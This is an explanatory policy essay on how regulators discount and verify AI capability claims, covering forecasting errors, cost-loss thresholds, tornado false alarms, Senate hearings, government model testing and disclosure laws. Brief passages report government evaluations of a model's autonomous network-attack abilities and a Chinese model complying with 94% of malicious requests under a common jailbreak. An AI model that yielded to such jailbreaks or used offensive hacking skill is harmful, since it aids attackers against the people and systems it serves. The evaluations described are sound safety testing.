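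According to HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials must make an explicit adjustment, which they should base on their own organisation's past errors if they have the records and on the general percentages if they don't. They must also reduce the benefits they expect, but the older guidance gives no standard percentage for this because the 2002 study lacked the data. Under that guidance, officials instead work out how far the benefits could fall short before the project stopped being worthwhile. Claims about what an AI system can do are mostly claims about benefits, so the best-known official discount is least useful for the claims that an institution judging AI most needs to discount.

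The government has also checked some of its discounts against later results. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, used data from 46 projects to advise adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects, in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), used data from 355 projects and put the figures at 19% and 60%, so the typical overrun was about half the earlier estimate, but large overruns were about as big as before.

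The consultancy's data on 5,303 computing projects are even more lopsided. The median project cost exactly what its planners had forecast, but the average overrun was 42% because some projects went far over budget. An official who added 42% to every estimate would have overestimated the cost of most projects and greatly underestimated the cost of the worst. Delays were more common in Britain, where the median of 36 computing projects took 51% longer than planned.

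Oxford Global Projects concluded that reference-class forecasting beats other methods only when the past projects are similar, large and numerous enough, and suggested that 20 to 30 similar projects can be enough. It also found that combining the outside view with a detailed study of the project gave the best results, much as Bayes' rule combines a prior with new evidence. The firm's database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, so the firm has some interest in the method's reputation.

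### Are biotechnology, nanotechnology and old AI booms the right comparison?

The choice of reference class can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose one adviser uses biotechnology and starts at 5%, while another uses recent AI claims and starts at 50%. The contract company's announcement moves them to 14% and 75%, and the independent test then moves them to 72% and 98%. The test brings them closer together, but institutions often have to decide before anyone has run one.

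The older technologies are useful for comparison mainly because the people involved behave in similar ways. AI companies raise money with promises, as biotechnology companies did, and their investors also fear missing a great success. People in every boom have had reasons to think that theirs was different, just as Kahneman's team had reasons to ignore the expert. An adviser who puts AI in its own reference class because it seems special may be taking the inside view without noticing.

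Forecasters also still overrate some new technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in its 2022 tournament were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median estimate was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50.

But the same participants greatly underestimated AI's scores on mathematics tests. If they had reduced all their forecasts of technical progress to allow for hype, they would have done better on hydrogen and even worse on AI. AI can progress faster because researchers can test a new model on the day it comes out, and a rival may match it within months. Engineers who want cheaper hydrogen have to build and run expensive plants, and a company with a new drug needs eight to ten years of trials. Once an AI model works, the company can run thousands of copies, whereas vaccines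 and pig kidneys have to be manufactured one by one.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that continued each existing trend. The institute cautions that this was partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Still, an official predicting next year's score on an AI benchmark will probably learn more from the last three years of scores than from the history of gene therapy.

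Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view may fail to predict an unprecedented outcome. Older AI booms are a particularly weak comparison, because the failure of hand-written rules in the 1980s is poor evidence about what neural networks will do next.

The older cases are much more useful for judging what happens after a system works, because hospitals, insurers and courts do not move faster just because software is quick to copy. Radiologists kept their jobs even though AI became good at reading images, and driverless taxis spread city by city.

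An adviser can therefore split a claim into parts and use a different reference class for each. Suppose a company predicts that AI will replace most contract lawyers by 2030. Recent AI results might suggest an 80% chance that a system will be able to do the work by then. The history of older technologies might suggest a 10% chance that, if a system can do the work, most firms will have reorganised around it by then. The combined probability is 8%. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how someone can be confident about the technology and still expect the prediction to fail.

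Use does not always lag behind expectations, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 forecasters underestimated the revenue of three leading AI companies by almost half. People can start paying for a chatbot long before their employers reorganise, so an institution should use separate reference classes for sales and for changes in how organisations work.

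### Why one flat discount fails

An institution might suspect the 421 forecasters of believing the hype. Most of them were readers or followers of a group that explains AI progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A cautious official might have reduced all their forecasts by 30%. The table compares some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

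| What they forecast | Median forecast | Reduced by 30% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 28% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 62% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, computer security | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $11.2 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

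The reduction would have made four of the five forecasts worse and improved only the forecast of public concern, though not by enough. These forecasts show that a group's errors can differ in size and direction between kinds of claims, so no single percentage can correct them all. They cover only one year, so they can't show that these forecasters will always be right about benchmarks.

A forecast also needs separate discounts for delay and for failure. The curriculum expert recalled that 40% of the teams never finished and the rest took at least seven years. An official who had only tripled the estimate would have allowed for the delay but not for the risk that the team would never finish.

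The contract company's promise of negotiation without a lawyer by the end of 2027 needs the same treatment. Suppose the regulator gives it a 10% chance of coming true on time, a 35% chance by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2040. The other 30% covers a later date or never. If the 2027 deadline passes unmet, and the regulator has learned nothing else, the chance of success by 2040 falls only from 70% to 67%. A missed deadline is a good reason to distrust the company's next date, but it is only weak evidence that the technology will never work. Many people wrongly concluded that gene therapy and neural networks never would.

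Evidence about obstacles should change the estimate more. If the regulator learns that the system still fails whenever the other side bluffs, and that several teams have tried and failed to fix this, the later probabilities should fall as well. If one team then solves the problem, those probabilities should rise quickly, as estimates for mRNA should have done after 2005.

An institution has to check its discounts against what happens. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to record their forecasts, and the project's staff found it useful to compare their own forecasts for 2025 with the results. A regulator can do the same by recording each claim, the probability it assigned, its reasons and the date when it will check the claim. If its discounts are right, about a quarter of the claims it assigned 25% should turn out true.

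Suppose a regulator expects 25% of capability claims to be true, and twelve out of twenty turn out to be. The regulator has been too sceptical, but should not switch all the way to 60%, because twenty claims are a small sample and their results may share a cause. One simple method is to treat the original 25% as if it came from twenty earlier cases, five of which were true. Adding the new results gives 17 out of 40, or about 43%. The regulator has to decide how many earlier cases the old estimate is worth, and should choose a smaller number when the technology is changing fast. If the estimate is worth only four cases, one of them true, the new figure is 13 out of 24, or about 54%.

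## What does each kind of error cost when institutions prepare for risks?

A regulator who gives a warning a 10% chance of being true thinks it is probably false, but may still be right to act on it, just as homeowners insure against fire without expecting one. Ignoring a claim means planning as if its probability were zero, which can be a much more harmful mistake than doubting it.

### When a doubtful claim is worth acting on

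Suppose an adviser warns a city that criminals will use AI to shut down its water supply next year. The city can spend $2 million on manual controls that would prevent a $50 million loss (the numbers are invented). The table shows what each choice would cost.

| | The attack comes | No attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| The city installs the controls | $2 million | $2 million |
| The city does nothing | $50 million | $0 |

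If the probability of an attack is *p*, doing nothing costs 50*p* million dollars on average, while the controls cost $2 million whether or not an attack happens. The controls are therefore cheaper when *p* is above 2/50, or 4%. This figure, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent, is called the cost-loss threshold. At a probability of 10%, doing nothing costs $5 million on average, so the city should buy the controls even though it will probably never need them. At 1%, doing nothing costs $500,000 on average, so the city should not buy them.

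The relevant probability here is the probability of the loss. It is usually lower than the probability that AI has the ability, because someone must also succeed in using that ability.

Weather forecasters have long used this rule. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run up the hill, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so the threshold is $60 divided by $600, or 10%. A boy who shouted whenever he saw a 10% chance of a wolf could be wrong nine times out of ten and still serve the village well, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three false alarms.

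### Where the rule goes wrong

If the manual controls would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 8%. The threshold falls if they also help during storms and ordinary breakdowns, because those benefits offset part of their cost.

The estimate of the loss may also be little more than a guess. If the loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $200 million, the threshold could range from 20% down to 1%. The rule also relies on averages, which treat ruin as just another large loss. Course notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that the probability of a catastrophe may fall below the threshold even though the catastrophe would bankrupt the client. A city that could not survive the loss should take precautions at lower probabilities than the rule suggests.

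The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone can invent a catastrophe large enough to justify any precaution. A loss of $2 trillion lowers the threshold for a $2 million precaution to one in a million, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance for something that has never happened. As with molecular assemblers, an official can ask how much of the route to the disaster has already been demonstrated. The official can also look for an equally speculative harm that the precaution might cause, such as delaying a cure for a future plague. If the two scenarios cancel out, neither should affect the decision.

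Institutions with limited budgets have to choose even among well-supported precautions. At a 10% probability, the water controls prevent an average of $2.50 in losses for each dollar spent. If a flood wall prevents $4 in losses per dollar, the city should build the wall first.

### Small steps before large ones

Officials can often study a risk before deciding whether to pay for full protection. Suppose protecting the water system would cost $20 million rather than $2 million. The threshold is then 40%, so a 10% chance of attack does not justify protecting it. But if a $1 million study could establish whether the attack would happen, the city could commission the study first and pay for protection only if it showed that an attack was coming. On average this would cost $3 million (1 + 10% × 20), against $5 million for doing nothing and $20 million for protecting the system at once.

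This assumes that the study gives the right answer and leaves time to act on it. If the study will probably finish too late, an early precaution is better. If it had only an even chance of finishing in time, the average cost would rise to $4.5 million, barely better than doing nothing.

A mistaken measure does less harm if officials can undo it. A reporting rule, for example, can have an expiry date. A company that holds back a model can release it a month later, but it can't recall the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) once it has published them. However, researchers and small companies may lose months of useful work while they wait for a delayed release.

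Companies and governments can also agree in advance on what would make them act. In an "if-then" commitment, which Bengio and colleagues list among current practices, a developer promises a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Someone who thinks the ability will never arrive can accept this, because the developer has to do little unless it does. The commitment works only if somebody tests for the ability and the developer keeps the promise.

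### What overclaiming costs

The harm from acting on a false or premature claim can far exceed the price of the precaution, as the American swine flu programme of 1976 shows.

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that as many as 230 soldiers there had caught it. In March, on the advice of federal scientists, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. Clinics began in October and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and in December officials stopped the programme because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that most patients recover from but that can kill. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated,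 or about 450 in all.

In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review of the vaccine programme for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody had asked for numbers at the time. Even at 2%, spending $135 million would have been justified if it prevented a loss of more than $6.75 billion. The 1918 flu killed about 675,000 Americans, so manufacturing the vaccine was easy to defend.

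Injecting the vaccine was a different decision from producing it, because side effects are not reversible. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for tying the two decisions together and for not planning when to reconsider. By the summer the virus still showed no sign of spreading beyond the base, and some scientists wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait. Officials made the serious objection that flu might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people, but they could have stated in March what evidence would make them switch to a stockpile.

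Governments can also base rules on the wrong feature of a technology. Bengio and colleagues point out that some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, so a model below the limit may be more capable than lawmakers expected. The limit was a reasonable guess, but laws take longer to change than training methods do.

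Institutions can also misdirect their attention. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, complains that the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies that year covered only models more powerful than any then available. The companies promised little about the reliability or economic effects of the products they were already selling.

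### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

People who prepare for risks often fear that one false alarm will ruin their credibility. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of this "cry wolf" effect because about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had not found that false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. They asked people, within a month of a warning, what they had actually done. A county's real false-alarm ratio predicted how people responded, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is puzzling, since people can hardly be reacting to a ratio they are unaware of. Perhaps local broadcasters pass on their own doubts, or the counties differ in some other way.

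A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, reached the opposite conclusion about behaviour. It surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states in 2016. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But about 88% of warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and nearly a third of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. With so few counties where warnings were accurate for comparison, the study could easily have missed an effect.

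Records of deaths are less prone to error than people's memories of how they behaved. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, after allowing for differences such as the strength of the tornado. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This is the best evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, but it is indirect because nobody observed whether the victims had ignored one.

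Individual accounts show how false alarms might weaken people's response to real ones. Nautilus quotes a resident of Carnation, a Washington town with a faulty emergency siren, who would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real before leaving. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes an Alabama weather forecaster who has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011.

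Together, the studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably do some harm, but they don't support the idea that a few will destroy trust. Avoiding false alarms also has drawbacks. Lim and colleagues report that American forecasters have cut the false-alarm ratio since 2012, but now detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice.

Roulston and Smith calculated how much forecasters should hold back warnings to stay credible. In their simplest model, the percentage of people who respond equals the warning threshold, so a threshold of 30% means that 30% of people respond. If the precaution costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. But when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very impatient with false alarms, raising the threshold saves less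 than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings and forecasters can rarely issue them. The response rates are assumptions, and Roulston and Smith say that the real relationship between thresholds and responses is poorly understood.

AI disasters probably resemble the rare events in this model, so waiting to warn until a disaster is nearly certain would gain little. The tornado figures don't apply to AI, however, because a tornado warning expires within about an hour, while many AI warnings have no date, so nobody can count the false ones.

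Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to give probabilities and leave the decision to others. A hospital and a café can then apply their own thresholds for acting to the same forecast. Someone who says "one chance in ten by the end of 2027" is not proved wrong if nothing happens, though listeners may remember only that the disaster never came.

### What underclaiming costs

An underestimate can lead an institution to skip a precaution that it would have taken with a better forecast. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the Mathematical Olympiad's gold-medal standard in time, and specialists gave it 8.6%. If the forecasts had been about a dangerous ability, and officials would take a precaution only if its probability was at least 4%, those who trusted the superforecasters would have done nothing. Officials who trusted the specialists would have acted, even though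 the specialists also thought the ability was unlikely to arrive in time.

Institutions that delay safeguards risk being unprotected when they need them, because safeguards take time to build. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. In a competition they describe, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. A hospital that learns this from its own security staff can replace its oldest systems over several budgets, but one that believed AI could not find serious flaws may have to replace them after an attack.

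Staff training suffers in the same way. If a benefits office's managers think AI can't forge a convincing doctor's letter, they have no reason to teach staff to phone the surgery to check. The missing training does no harm until good forgeries arrive, but the office may then pay false claims for months before anyone notices.

Underclaiming can also damage credibility. Samuel Bowman warned fellow language researchers that they could lose influence if the public saw that the systems worked better than researchers had said. Suppose a law firm tells staff that chatbots can't summarise a contract, and a junior lawyer then gets a good summary from one. The lawyer may also disregard the firm's warning that chatbots sometimes invent clauses, and may use the tool without telling anyone. Researchers have studied this loss of trust much less than the loss of trust caused by false tornado warnings.

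### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between these two kinds of error the "evidence dilemma." AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, which can become entrenched, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

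Evidence arrives slowly for several reasons. Developers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Companies keep much of the information about their training data and internal tests private, and some use models internally that are more capable than any that outsiders can examine. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent scientists can't build their own to check. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

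Waiting will not solve these problems, because somebody has to produce the evidence. Governments can require test results, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures. These measures are relatively cheap and would be useful whether the danger proves large or small.

But some evidence appears only after the harm has happened. Officials can't wait for an engineered pandemic before deciding whether to prepare for one. For such risks, they have to act on indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests of what a model can explain to a novice, and accept a high chance that the preparation will prove unnecessary. The dilemma doesn't justify every early rule, since acting too soon is one of its two dangers.

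### Are warnings about AI a kind of advertising?

Some critics suspect that companies warn that their own products could end the world in order to make them seem impressive. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology's power and then presents that power as a menace. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) argues more bluntly that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill us all, because attention brings investment. Comparing the dates of the warnings with the amount of news coverage just before them could test this claim.

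Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, tries to explain why gloomy stories about technology attract so much attention. Technologies compete for limited public attention, and by about 2010 promises of cured diseases and enhanced humans had become too optimistic to be credible, and stories of disruption took their place. Audétat's main example is a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. The figure was widely repeated, sometimes as a prediction for 2034. The next year the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions that new jobs would balance the losses, and hardly anyone noticed. In 2017 a pupil of about 16 told Audétat that what school was teaching "is going to be useless tomorrow".

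Pessimism may not have made the story spread, since the Pew report also lacked a striking number. How a story spreads doesn't show whether it is true. Audétat also cites experts who said there were no grounds for the idea of machines that could compete with any kind of human ability. That judgment is a capability claim, which research on public attention can't support.

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 is a well-known test of the charge. In February 2019 the company announced that the model could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but said it would withhold the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. Headline writers called it too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of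 misuse. By then two young computer scientists had already published their own copy.

The warning looks exaggerated for GPT-2 itself, but it was much better as a warning about where language models were heading, since Bengio and colleagues report that people now use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. The precaution was also reversible and did little harm, because outsiders waited only nine months for the full model. OpenAI may have lost credibility over it, as critics still bring up GPT-2 when a company says a new model is dangerous.

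A claim isn't false just because someone has a motive for making it. Someone who sells fire alarms may be right that a building's wiring is dangerous. When a company warns about its own product, an official should ask for the test results, as they would for a product launch. Companies can also have the opposite motive, since one that wants to avoid regulation benefits when people dismiss its product's dangers as hype.

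### Distraction or late preparation?

O'Shaughnessy argues that talk of superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at almost everything, distorts policy even if nobody is being dishonest. Governments have limited staff and political capital, so work on hypothetical systems leaves less of both for privacy, fairness and jobs. Fear of an imminent superintelligence could also justify expensive measures, such as requiring a licence to train an advanced model, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. And treating AI as a security matter moves decisions to forums such as the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

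Some of the technical assumptions behind this case no longer hold up well. O'Shaughnessy argued in 2023 that scientists deserved the credit for AI's supposed discoveries, because they had recast the problems in a form that AI could handle. It is hard to say the same of the mathematical results that OpenAI's model produced in 2026, mostly from a single prompt. The argument about licences holds up better, because licences could still favour large companies however capable the models became.

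People who think preparation is already late point out that AI is progressing quickly while laws take years. They add that the victims of an accident may have had no part in building the system, and that a company loses ground to competitors if it alone is careful. They can accept that superintelligence is uncertain and still want precautions, because a 10% chance may be well above the threshold for acting. They also deny that present and future risks always compete for attention. An incident-reporting rule, for example, can help both a person refused a loan by a faulty system and a researcher looking for early signs of something worse.

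A government could partly settle whether one kind of work crowds out the other by counting the staff and money it gives to each and checking whether one budget shrinks when the other grows. It is harder to resolve disagreements over measures such as licences, which are expensive and do little for people harmed by today's systems. Supporters of a licence should state the probability and size of the loss it would prevent, and opponents should estimate what it would cost small developers. If a licence is worth its cost only when the probability of that loss exceeds 30%, and nobody puts it above 10%, a cheaper rule requiring tests before release would be easier to defend.

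## How do institutions check capability claims, and where do they fail?

An institution needs a probability it can trust before it can compare a risk with a threshold for acting. Legislators often get these probabilities from witnesses at hearings, who may have something to sell. Since 2023 governments have added disclosure rules, penalties for false advertising and their own tests, but none of these covers all five kinds of claim in the contract company's announcement.

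### What senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted passages into themes from 15 hours of testimony at six AI oversight hearings, which a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach highlighted three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead if American values are to survive. By one of Leach's counts, ten of sixteen witnesses came from the technology industry, though the paper also gives the total number of witnesses as 21.

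Some claims lost their qualifications between hearings. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses". The computer scientist Stuart Russell valued AI that matched people at almost everything at $14 quadrillion or more, without explaining the figure to the senators. Leach concludes that such beliefs took the place of evidence.

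The study shows that senators repeated speculative claims, but Leach chose examples to represent each theme and did not count how often senators dropped a qualification or trace any claim into a bill. A few of the quoted claims were less speculative than Leach suggests. Senator Dick Durbin mentioned software that could turn a sketch on a napkin into a working website, and OpenAI had demonstrated something very similar two months earlier.

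Two of Leach's premises are questionable. The first is that AI models copy and do not learn. This is partly a choice of words, but if it means that models can only reproduce existing work, the mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against it, since nobody had proved those results before. The second is that the technology will never live up to the hype, which is a forecast with no date and little evidence, much like the ones Leach criticises. The finding about the senators doesn't depend on either premise, since even someone who expects AI to cure cancer can object when a committee chair leaves out "one day".

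Consulting more experts would not necessarily help institutions check capability claims. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a University of Edinburgh thesis, draws on historical documents and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. Few specialists had taken part in the debates that shaped policy, and well-known people without technical training had much more influence. The specialists complained that hype led the public to expect or fear more than they could deliver, but many also admitted that they often exaggerated slightly to win funding.

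Galanos interviewed a small group in one country before chatbots became popular, so the thesis can't show how common such exaggeration is now. It does suggest that British policymakers heard too little from specialists, whereas the senators heard a great deal from people with a financial interest. In both cases, somebody still had to check the specialists' claims. A committee clerk could at least read each claim back to the witness along with its conditions.

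### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models itself. In April 2026 it tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which Anthropic had said was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

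This independently supported a claim that many people had reason to suspect was advertising. AISI also said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A negative result from the same evaluation soon went out of date. Mythos had failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the simulation's ordinary computer network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of the Mythos preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

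AISI has also had trouble keeping its tests hard enough. Its collection of shorter tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on computing. AISI can no longer use the collection to measure how much the best models are improving, and it is building harder simulations with active defenders.

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind the frontier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put it about eight months behind. The table compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which DeepSeek's figures suggested it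 roughly matched.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025, competition mathematics | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning (questions not public) | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, translating software between programming languages (questions not public) | 60% | 44% |

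DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 score similarly on familiar public tests but far apart on tests with unpublished questions. CAISI combined all its results on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 199 points below Opus 4.6, so on a task that Opus solves half the time, DeepSeek should succeed about a quarter of the time.

CAISI's result is credible because it chose its tests before seeing any scores, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The gap may exist because DeepSeek trained on public test questions, because it reported the tests that suited its model, or because the model is weaker at long tasks. An institution choosing a model can use the eight-month figure without knowing which explanation is right.

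The political use of these tests is harder to defend. When CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* included a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The study did find serious security weaknesses. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. But no benchmark can show that relying on foreign AI in general is shortsighted. CAISI has since published findings that favour Chinese companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, as probably the most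 capable model with downloadable weights at its release.

The larger worry is whether the office can keep working and publishing. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned in July, according to a letter from Representative Khanna (2026). An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the office's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. According to the same story, officials asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that American testing has little influence on what happens to the models.

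NIST's list of publications shows that since June the centre has assessed several Chinese models, one jointly with AISI, and issued guidance on responding to incidents, but it shows no assessment of an American model in that time. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In a letter to the White House, Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the administration had ordered the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. He also noted that an executive order of 2 June had set up a classified process for testing AI's hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding when to share results with developers and researchers. Secrecy can be reasonable when a result would help attackers, but it also means that a state regulator or a hospital can get the American government's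 opinion of a Chinese company's claims more easily than its opinion of an American company's.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so its own name includes the kind of capability claim it exists to check. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. An official who reads that the centre has evaluated a "super intelligence" system cannot tell from that label what the system can do.

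Government tests are best at checking whether a model did something once and whether it does it reliably under stated conditions. They reveal less about performance in ordinary working conditions, since AISI's test networks, for example, were undefended. The American centre may get closer with its draft guidance on measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it, published in November as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). No government tester checks claims that AI will transform an industry, and trends in test scores give only limited help with forecasts. Within three months, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, and the next two models beat both trends.

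### Disclosure and independent verification

A government can also require companies to publish some of what they know about their models. In 2024, Google and other developers voluntarily committed to being open about how they assessed the risks of frontier models, but Google took about three weeks to publish any safety document after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish information to a clear standard, and outside evaluators would check it. Evaluators and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Companies would also report harmful incidents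 after release, since earlier testing can't catch everything.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the law does not require developers to let outsiders check anything.

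One provision of the law is unusual because it covers claims that understate what a model can do. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company could therefore break the law by saying its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon when its own tests suggested otherwise.

The European Union asks for more verification. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to make a serious effort to draw out what those models can do when testing them, to bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and to send a report to the EU's AI Office. Much of this information goes only to the regulator, so a hospital or a foreign government may never see it. Signing the code is voluntary, although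 the Act itself is binding. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it will use that power well.

These rules mainly cover claims about what a frontier model can reliably do, and only where the ability is dangerous. They would reveal very little about the contract company, which probably builds its product on another firm's model. They don't cover its 94% figure, its statement that law firms can start using the system today, or its promise for 2027.

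### Penalties for false claims

Advertising law covers the ordinary products that AI safety laws leave out. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Lawyers call such exaggeration "AI washing".

Workado advertised a tool that it said could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The law firm Benesch reports that the FTC put the true figure at 53%, barely better than chance. The figures differed largely because Workado's model had learned mainly from academic writing, while the 53% was for general text of the kind its customers were likely to check. The FTC could judge the claim because Workado had named a task and a number. It ordered the company to stop making the claim and to tell customers about the order, but did not fine it.

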